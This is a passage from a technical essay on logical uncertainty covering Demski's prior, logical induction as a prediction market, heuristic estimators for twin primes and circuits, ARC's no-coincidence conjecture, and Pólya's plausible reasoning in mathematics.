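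As long as nothing has ruled x out, it could be the next sentence drawn, however many implications the troll has shown, so its probability never falls below μ(x). Not-x could also come next, so the probability of x never rises above 1 − μ(not-x). With the chances in the toy example, the credence in A would stay between 0.5 and 0.8 until a theorem settled A.

The credences also converge, whatever order the theorems come in. For any unsettled x, one can choose a finite list of sentences long enough that the process will almost certainly draw x or not-x before any unsettled sentence not on the list. A finite list allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point the troll's theorems will have ruled out every combination they ever will. The troll can cause large swings before then, but afterwards new theorems can barely change the credence in x. The limit depends only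 on which theorems eventually arrive, and it is coherent if they include all the theorems of PA. This doesn't conflict with the uncomputability proof, because a program can compute the credences at each stage but not their limit.

The floor and ceiling barely constrain the credences in most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version, noted that the values of μ cannot add up to more than 1. Fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a floor above 1 per cent, and the credences in nearly all the others can still swing from almost 0 to almost 1 before they settle. Another commenter called the solution "a bit cheaty". The mathematician always assumes that theorems arrive at random from a fixed distribution, even after a thousand theorems that all count against x.

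This resistance to change makes the prior safe, but it also prevents the mathematician from learning much. Someone who has seen the first million digits of π should expect about a tenth of the next thousand to be 7s, but Eisenstat's construction doesn't guarantee that the mathematician will expect this before seeing the proofs.

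## Logical induction

Someone who cannot yet calculate a remote digit of π should give each of its ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to test whether algorithms can assign sensible probabilities to results they cannot yet calculate, using the first digits of a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3. The sequence starts with 3^3 = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is 3^3^3^…^3, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

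The proportion of powers of 3 that start with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. This is because 3^k starts with a 1 when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proportion follows Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. Unless there is a shortcut for finding the first digits of the towers, 0.30103 is the only reasonable credence that a number late in the sequence starts with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its credences approach 0.30103 along the sequence while it runs within a time limit far too short to calculate the numbers.

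A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the program, so the generalised test covers every "irreducible pattern". This is a sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin to any fast enough program. More exactly, the pattern has probability p if, whenever a fast program of k bits selects sentences from it, the proportion of true sentences among the first m selected is within c × k × √(log log m) / √m of p, where c is a constant. Real coin tosses stay within such a margin with probability 1. Nobody has proved that the towers form an irreducible pattern, but it is a natural guess.

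The algorithm in the paper passes the generalised test by comparing reference classes, which are sets of sentences that short, fast programs can recognise. It tries many candidate values P for a sentence's probability. For every class Y that contains the sentence, it looks for another class X that also contains it, such that the proportion of truths among the settled sentences in the overlap of X and Y is close to P. P receives a larger penalty if X has a longer description, or if a discrepancy between the proportion and P rests on more settled sentences. The algorithm chooses the P whose largest penalty across all Y is smallest. If the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, a P near p receives a small penalty for every Y because the pattern itself can serve as X. Any other P receives a large penalty when Y is the pattern.

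Passing the test does not guarantee that credences in related sentences are consistent with one another. The algorithm's credences in a theorem, its double negation, its quadruple negation and so on approach 1, but if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, it is unclear whether the corresponding credences converge. The paper left open whether one algorithm could pass the generalised test and also approach coherent credences. In *Logical Induction*, published the following year, Garrabrant and colleagues obtained both kinds of behaviour from a single criterion, although their algorithm doesn't keep to the test's time limit.

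### A market in sentences

The criterion describes a reasoner as a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. The price of φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ on that day.

The reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The process can be very slow, and the reasoner must assign sensible probabilities to statements long before the proofs arrive.

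A trader is a program that computes its orders for each day n in time polynomial in n. The size of an order can depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny price change never makes an order jump. Without this rule there might be no workable prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.50". If a trader could buy χ whenever its price was below 0.50 and sell it otherwise, the trader would win at any price the reasoner posted. Under the continuity rule, a trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 has to do neither at some price in between.

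Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in unsettled sentences by considering many possible worlds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if every theorem on that day's list is true in it. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded across all days and plausible worlds but its possible gains are not. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

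The logical induction criterion is weaker than the standard ban on Dutch books, under which a single guaranteed loss is proof of irrationality. A logical inductor can lose money to a trader many times, as long as the total is finite.

### Selling an overpriced digit

Suppose a market prices one new sentence each day, stating that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits become more remote over time. A tenth of the digits are 7s, but the market keeps pricing the sentences at 0.20. A trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 sentences receives 200 dollars. About 100 of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about 100 dollars and keeps the other 100. After 10,000 settled bets the gain is about 1,000 dollars, and it keeps growing as long as the price stays at 0.20. At a price of 0.11 the trader would gain only about 10 dollars per 1,000 bets, though the total would still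 grow without limit, and at 0.10 the trader would have no advantage.

These gains count only if the trader's possible losses stay limited, which depends on how many bets are still open. Until the deductive process settles a digit, that digit is a 7 in some plausible world, where the trader loses 80 cents on the share. Truth tables do not link different digits, so until theorems connect them, *all* the open digits are 7s in some plausible world. The table compares two traders on day 1,000. Each has gained 1 dollar from ten settled bets, one of which was on a digit that turned out to be 7.

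| Trader | Open bets | Value if every open digit is a 7 | Value if no open digit is a 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells a share every day | 990 | −791 | 199 |
| Never has more than one open bet | 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

If proofs take longer and longer to arrive, the first trader's worst-case loss keeps growing, so it doesn't exploit the market even though its bets are good. The second trader bets much less often but can lose at most 80 cents on its one open bet. After 1,000 settled bets, its holdings are worth about 99 dollars even in the worst case. Those 1,000 settlements might take longer than the age of the universe, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline.

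To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader could sell nothing at prices up to 0.15 and then increase the amount steadily to a full share at 0.20.

Because shares are valued by plausible worlds, traders can also gain from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can neither prove nor refute φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for 5 dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, every plausible world makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader has gained at least 5. The reasoner therefore has to keep the prices of such sentences consistent with each other too.

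### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, some program meets the criterion. They start with a single trader whose order for the day is a known function of the prices, and look for prices at which the trader cannot gain anything from that order.

Suppose the trader buys 5 × (0.10 − x) shares of a sentence when its price is x, where a negative number means selling. One rule for adjusting the price adds the trader's order to it, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a price of 0.20, the trader sells half a share, so the rule gives 0.20 − 0.50, which it cuts off at 0. At a price of 0, the trader buys half a share, so the rule gives 0.50. At 0.10, the trader does nothing, so the price stays the same. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged, even when there are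 thousands of sentences and the order for each depends on the prices of the others. At these unchanged prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0, so none of its orders can make a profit in any world.

The fixed prices may be irrational numbers, so the program searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list of prices at which the day's order gains at most 2^-n dollars in every world. Over all days these gains add up to less than 1 dollar, so this trader never exploits the market.

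The remaining problem is to defend against infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by combining the traders into one firm. No program can determine in every case whether another program runs in polynomial time, so they list every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and the firm ignores any program that has not produced a valid order when its limit is up. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, so the firm includes only finitely many traders each day.

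A trader that loses without limit could cancel out the gains of a good one. To prevent this, the firm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that would take its total losses above b in some plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the firm includes a copy of every trader for each whole number b. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^-(k+b). Each copy loses at most b dollars before this scaling, so the firm loses at most 2 dollars on all the copies together.

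Suppose some polynomial-time trader exploited the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget, and that copy's gains would grow without limit even after scaling, while the other copies could lose at most 2 dollars in total. The firm would then exploit the market too. But the reasoner sets each day's prices so that the firm gains less than 1 dollar in total, so no such trader exists.

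A toy market with two traders shows how budgets improve prices. At price x, one trader buys 3 × (0.10 − x) shares in each digit sentence and the other buys 0.50 − x. Their orders cancel at x = 0.20, where the first sells 0.3 of a share to the second. Since only a tenth of the digits are 7s, the second trader loses an average of 3 cents per bet. With a budget of 3 dollars, it can place about 100 bets before it runs out of money and the price moves to 0.10.

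### Patterns the reasoner must learn

Most theorems about logical inductors have similar proofs. If the prices did not reflect some pattern that a fast program can describe, a trader could use that pattern to exploit the prices.

The simplest theorem of this kind concerns provable patterns. Suppose a polynomial-time program outputs an infinite sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, …. Then P_n(φ_n), the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

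To see why, suppose that P_n(φ_n) were below 0.90 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days and wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence. The share would then be worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, a gain of more than 10 cents, and the trader could buy another the next time the price was below 0.90. The trader would never risk more than a dollar at a time, but its gains would grow without limit, and the criterion rules this out. The same argument works for any other price below 1.

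To be legitimate, this trader has to increase its order gradually as the price falls, which satisfies the continuity rule. It also has to limit the number of steps it spends each day checking whether the deductive process has proved a sentence, because the check can take too long. It counts a share as open until the check succeeds, which delays its purchases but doesn't stop them.

For example, suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, and PA can prove this for any particular input by running the program but cannot prove it in general. The statements "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 for input n" are easy to write down, so their prices approach 1 by day n even if running the program takes until day 2^n. The separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 must also add up to nearly 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three at once. The earlier condition of inductive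 coherence covered sets of three like this one. Logical inductors also learn more complicated relations, so if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the seven prices come to add up to about 3, even when nobody knows which three are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

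The theorem about pseudorandom frequencies covers the digits of π. If the truths in a sequence have frequency p, and no selection rule that a trader could use picks out a subsequence with a different frequency, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p. The trader in the proof is essentially the one who sold overpriced digits. It bets on only some of the digits, so the proof requires the frequency to be p among those as well. If remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10, then moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known. The theorem assumes this unpredictability and does not help prove it.

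Sometimes the overall frequency of true sentences never converges. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block claims that the same unpredictable digit is even, with a different digit for each block. A credence of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence at first. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block, of 10,000, is false, the proportion falls to 10 per cent or less. Buying shares in all 1,000 sentences of one block amounts to a single large bet, so a stronger version of the theorem considers only selections that put limited weight on sentences whose answers are still outstanding. It gives the right price of 0.5 here.

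### Settled prices and self-trust

The price of each sentence converges over time. If a price kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining 20 cents each time without knowing whether the sentence was true. Prices converge under any deductive process, so a teacher who chooses the order of the theorems can't push a logical inductor's credences up and down forever the way Demski's troll does to a mathematician who conditions on each theorem.

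The limiting prices are coherent. If the limiting price of a theorem were only 0.90, for example, a trader could wait until it was proved and then buy a share every day for an immediate gain of nearly 10 cents. Similar traders enforce the addition rule.

If PA can't refute a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is above 0. Suppose the price fell towards 0 instead. A trader with 1 dollar could spend at most 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, at most 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. It would collect unlimited shares for no more than 1 dollar, and since PA never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which they all paid. The trader would therefore exploit the market, even if the sentence was false and the shares never paid anything.

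One such sentence is "PA is inconsistent", which PA cannot refute if PA is consistent. A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems therefore never becomes certain that PA is consistent, and it does not satisfy Gaifman's condition for learning generalisations. Sawin and Demski's result implies that little improvement on this is possible. The inductor does learn to trust PA for practical purposes. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1.

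A logical inductor is a program, so arithmetic can express statements about its future prices, and the inductor assigns credences to those statements. It can use these credences to calculate the expected future price of a sentence. Suppose the price of φ_n on day n is 0.30 but its expected price on some later day is 0.50. A trader could buy now and plan to sell then. A theorem shows that the gap between the current price and the expected later price shrinks toward zero as n grows, for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can generate.

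A related theorem shows that a logical inductor comes to trust its later credences. Roughly, its credence in φ, assuming it will later give φ a credence above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This needs an exception for sentences about the inductor's own credences. Let φ be "the inductor's later credence in φ will be below 0.50". If that later credence is exactly 0.50, φ is false, so the inductor shouldn't trust that credence. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with a condition that takes effect gradually as the later credence rises past the threshold.

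The inductor's price on day n for the sentence "my price on day n is below 0.80" approaches 0.80 as n grows. It gets so close that no fast trader can predict which side of 0.80 it will fall on, and a bet on "below" looks 80 per cent likely to win. This is consistent with the earlier proof that every computable assignment of credences is badly wrong about some sentence that a finite calculation can settle. The price on day n is far from the sentence's truth value, which is 0 or 1, but on later days the inductor can calculate what that price was and correct its price for the sentence.

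### Incoherent on any given day

The standard norms still apply to a logical inductor's deductive process, which supplies theorems of classical logic, and to its limiting prices, which obey the probability axioms. On any particular day, its prices can break those axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, and prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 but ψ at only 0.01. The usual formula would put the probability of φ given ψ at 1,200 per cent, so their definition of conditional probability caps it at 100 per cent.

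The construction starts with very little logic built in. If we number the basic sentences and hide their meanings, it receives only a stream of messages such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true". Truth tables limit which worlds are plausible, but the laws for "every" and "some" have to be supplied as theorems.

The criterion even allows an inductor to set every price to 0 on day 23. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, because a trader can only gain a finite amount from those days. By the standard Dutch book argument, however, the reasoner is irrational, because on day 23 anyone could get a share in φ and a share in not-φ for free and be sure of a dollar.

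Unlike I. J. Good's weakened axiom, logical induction gives guidance before a proof is found. Under logical induction, credences are defective if they persistently fail to reflect a pattern that a fast program can find, even if all the proofs are out of reach. However, this standard applies only to an endless series of credences, not to the credences held on a single day.

### How long "eventually" can take

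Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical. To check one list of candidate prices, it must consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the day's orders. With 100 sentences, that is 2^100 assignments, and there may be a huge number of lists to check.

Better programming can't remove all of this computation, because no logical inductor for PA can calculate its prices in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate in advance the day's price of the sentence "my price today is below 0.50". It could then buy if the sentence was true and sell if it was false, gaining at least 50 cents each time. By holding only one bet at a time, it would exploit the market. A reasoner therefore has to be slower than the traders it is protected against. Limiting the traders to linear time, for example, would allow a faster inductor, but it would learn fewer patterns.

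The lack of convergence rates matters even more to someone with a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any sentence and a margin, such as 0.01, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is a theorem of PA, which is impossible. One would search for a proof while also trying smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price outside the margin after the calculated day. A theorem has a proof, and the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem converges to a limit below 1, so one of the searches would always succeed.

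The construction limits certain mistakes. The firm gains less than 1 dollar, and the other traders' losses cost it at most 2 dollars, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the twentieth trader on the list buys theorems priced below 0.90 with a budget of 1 dollar, it gains less than about 6.3 million dollars. It can therefore complete at most about 63 million full-share purchases, each gaining 10 cents or more. But k is the trader's position in a list of all programs, and there are about a billion programs of 30 bits. For a trader in the billionth place, the limit is about 2^1,000,000,000 dollars. The limit also counts settled bets, and the time between settlements can be as long as the proofs take.

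The construction is a proof of concept more than advice for a reasoner in a hurry.

Logical induction guarantees nothing about the credence it gives a single statement by a fixed deadline. Its theorems concern the nth sentence of a sequence on day n, for large n, and an inductor can assign any probability to one sentence on one day. Logical inductors are still an improvement on the approximations to Demski's earlier prior. An inductor can have absurd credences about a program's outputs for a long time, but it can't keep making that mistake about later and later outputs if a fast program can describe the pattern.

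### Deciding what to think about

Logical induction doesn't account for the time and effort of thinking, which L. J. Savage wanted to allow for. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct the algorithm towards it, and the algorithm works on whatever sentences the traders mention. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate computing time and use an inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be relevant, but they call this speculative. Later work on bounded rational inductive agents applies similar ideas to choices.

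Two older puzzles also remain partly open. Until someone refutes a statement, an inductor can give it a positive price, so one can ask what would follow if it were true. The answers may well be sensible, but no theorem guarantees this, and the price of a refuted statement tends to 0. On the problem of old evidence, an inductor does get better at finding patterns in facts it already has, but it does so by going through all polynomial-time traders in turn, which is a poor model of how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

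Garrabrant and colleagues also left open whether a program limited to a narrow subject and a modest collection of very fast traders would learn useful logical patterns in a reasonable time. The program could use standard approximation methods to find prices at which the traders' orders nearly cancel. The theorems don't show whether this would work, so someone would have to build the program to find out.

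### Predicting another program

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests a use for logical induction in games between computer programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it.

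Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can verify that if φ has a proof, both programs will find the proof they need and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, φ is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.

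FairBot has only two responses, depending on whether it finds a proof. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and that a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would supply one. The theorems fit this use best if the agent meets a long series of programs and eventually learns how each behaves. They don't restrict what the price could be in a single game.

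## Heuristic estimates and how they have fared

The theorems about logical induction concern infinite sequences of questions, but mathematicians also form opinions about single statements, often from short calculations that are far from being proofs. One such statement concerns SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can try all 2^256 inputs of 256 bits to see whether any produces a string of zeros. But if every output bit behaves like a separate coin toss, a given input produces only zeros with probability 2^-256, and the chance that at least one input does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

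Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use this example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and name the rule behind it. Under the presumption of independence, someone who has estimated P(A) and P(B) and knows of no connection between A and B estimates P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revises that estimate if they later notice a connection.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x numbers near x is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Christiano and colleagues estimate the number of pairs below N as N/(ln N)², which gives 2.33 million for N = 10^9. This is a little low even if independence holds, because it applies the density of primes near 10^9 to the whole range, and primes are more common among smaller numbers.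 Adding up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range gives 2.59 million, still below the true count of 3,424,506.

The estimate is too low because whether a prime divides x affects whether it divides x + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but 1/3 for x and x + 2, since x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In general, each prime p above 2 multiplies the estimate by (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

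| Divisors allowed for | New factor | Estimated pairs below 10^9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2,594,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 5,189,000 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 3,891,000 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 3,648,000 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 3,547,000 |
| All primes | – | 3,425,000 |

The factors multiply to about 1.32. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that this correction is right in the limit, so that no further connection matters. Up to 10^9, their formula gives 3,425,308 pairs, 802 too many, an error of about 0.02 per cent.

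Terence Tao stated the rule for such corrections in 2012. If events have a known connection and nobody suspects any other, the rule is to treat them as independent after accounting for whatever causes the connection. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes Tao's heuristic case for another conjecture in number theory as perhaps the closest earlier work.

In the second row of the table, the argument about odd numbers is valid, but it moves the estimate from 24 per cent too low to 52 per cent too high. Christiano and colleagues think that even an ideal reasoner would have this problem. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing more about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

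### Conclusions that more knowledge can overturn

The same calculation for x and x + 1 also predicts about 2.6 million pairs of primes below 10^9, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, and someone who missed this would get both predictions wrong despite following the rule correctly.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, a property called monotonicity. Heuristic estimates lack this property because they depend partly on the absence of a known connection. A new argument can therefore overturn an estimate without showing that any earlier premise was false. The probability of 1 in the example accounts only for failure by chance under the independence assumptions, not for the possibility of an overlooked connection.

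Fermat's last theorem shows both small and large revisions. It says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a given a, the number of sums a^n + b^n with b no larger than a is a, and they lie in a range of length a^n. The number of perfect nth powers in that range is about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a. If the sums and the powers are unrelated, the expected number of matches is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2). Summing over all a gives a 2.8 per cent chance of any solution for n = 4 and 0.14 per cent for n = 5. For n = 3 the total is infinite, so the estimated chance of a solution is 1.

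Christiano and colleagues then revise the figure for n = 4. Checking a = 6 by hand and finding no solution lowers it from 2.8 to 2.3 per cent. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so solutions for different values of a are connected, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 1.4 per cent. Allowing for how powers are spread out raises it to 1.7 per cent, and allowing for the remainders they leave when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent. A solution remains unlikely after all these revisions.

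For cubes the conclusion reverses. The estimate predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and a search finds none, which could happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises in this way from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

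Such reversals seem rare. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solutions in positive integers, whereas the independence calculation predicts infinitely many, though very sparse. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4.

### Programs that weigh heuristic arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues want a similar procedure for heuristic arguments and call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. A logical inductor doesn't do this job. It could learn from a long record that heuristic arguments predict well, but it would not automatically assign a higher probability to a claim about twin primes when shown a heuristic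 argument for it.

They ask a good estimator to meet several conditions:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant, and its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- Once it has a suitable version of a proof that a quantity is not negative, its estimate of that quantity is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments, repeated arguments and the order of the arguments make no difference.
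- If no argument connects X with Y, its estimate of X × Y is the product of its separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator that met them all. To study the difficulty, they use circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple operations. For example, a circuit might take two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute (z₁ + z₂) × (1 + z₂). The task is to estimate its average output without running it.

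| Step | Treating the factors as independent | Tracking covariances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of z₁ + z₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of 1 + z₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of the two factors | Assumed to be 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the product | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 |

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Here it is 1 because both factors contain z₂, whose variance is 1. The second estimate is exactly right, because multiplying out the brackets gives z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², and only the last term has a nonzero mean.

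Longer circuits need more than this, since three or more quantities can be related in ways that can't be detected by looking at pairs. One can track these higher relations too, but their number grows quickly. The natural shortcut is to use the arguments to identify which relations matter and treat the rest as zero.

That shortcut can give impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, so the program uses 0. It then estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues had no efficient repair of this kind for the higher relations. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would make the estimates consistent with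 the proof that squares are not negative, but would discard the information behind them.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes further consistency conditions. One is iterated estimation. Suppose an estimator, given one argument, estimates a quantity at 90.5. Given the same argument, its prediction of its own estimate after a second argument must also be 90.5. If that prediction were higher, the current estimate should already be higher. Another condition, error orthogonality, requires roughly that the estimates from some of the arguments can't be used to predict the error in the estimate from all of them. These conditions rule out some bad estimators but don't provide a method for building a good one.

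### Whether every coincidence has a reason

The approach assumes that when an independence estimate fails badly, someone can find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses a version of this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers wanted to explain why mathematicians believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

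In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave remainder 1. The heuristic explanation came many decades later. Primes and their powers together should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave remainder 3.

The center's conjecture makes the principle precise for reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of their outputs would also end in n zeros with probability 2^-n, so we would expect about 2^n such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is below 10^-444. Yet some circuits have none, such as the one that flips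 every bit.

According to the conjecture, a polynomial-time program accepts each of these unusual circuits when given a suitable, reasonably short piece of advice, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the advice. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers expect to be false. At 99 per cent, the advice only has to make the coincidence plausible, as a heuristic argument does, rather than prove it.

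An earlier version, about circuits that output 1 for every input, turned out to be uninteresting because a program could try a few random inputs and ignore the advice. The follow-up *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. The center thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable in standard set theory, since a proof would have to rule out pure luck, so the case for it is itself heuristic.

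Researchers have more concrete results from comparing such estimates with random sampling, the usual way to estimate a circuit's average output. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimator given a suitable explanation of a circuit's structure can always match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested an extension of covariance tracking on neural networks, which are circuits made of layers of similar units. Their networks had random weights and 256 units per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, their best methods had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed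 versions did worse than sampling. They have no comparable guarantees for trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

### Evidence from verified consequences

Suppose the independence estimate for a circuit's average output is 0, and someone tries 100 of its 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator based only on structural reasons would rise to 100/2^n, because the trials show the output for only those 100 inputs. Almost anyone would instead conclude that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. Mathematicians reason in this second way too, and in the 1950s George Pólya described the patterns they follow. The most basic is that if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible, especially if B seemed unlikely before.

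This follows from Bayes's rule. Someone who has noticed that A implies B has P(B | A) = 1, so their credence in A after verifying B is P(A)/P(B). If their credence in A starts at 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Credence in B before the check | Credence in A after it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |

If B is a matter of arithmetic, the calculation needs a reasoner who is not logically omniscient and can still be uncertain about B.

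In a long series of checks, each new success raises confidence in the conjecture only to the extent that the success was in doubt. If a person who has seen a million successes is 99.9 per cent sure of the next one, that success multiplies their credence by only about 1.001.

Pólya also included analogy. If A resembles B and B becomes more credible, A becomes somewhat more credible. In Bayesian terms, A and B might have a common ground, and evidence for B is evidence for that ground. Pólya thought such patterns determine whether a belief should become stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

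Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, doubted that this kind of evidence is well suited to mathematics. MacFie quotes his complaint that mathematics has none of the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. The number 7 isn't a random sample from the numbers, and what is true of small numbers may be false of large ones.

How strongly testing individual cases supports a conjecture depends on the conjecture. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map. For this theorem and some similar claims, MacFie cites results showing that if any counterexample existed, almost every sufficiently large random instance would also be one. Successfully four-colouring a single large random map would then be strong evidence for the theorem, if we knew how large the map had to be. Checking every number up to some limit is a much weaker test of a conjecture whose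 exceptions can start arbitrarily late.

### Where the primes stop looking random

This kind of check misled the number theorist Franz Mertens. He studied a running total, M(n), over the positive whole numbers up to n that aren't divisible by any square above 1. Each of these numbers adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. In 1897, after tabulating the first 10,000 values, Mertens conjectured that M(n) stays between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific exception. Computers have since checked every n up to 10^16 and found none.

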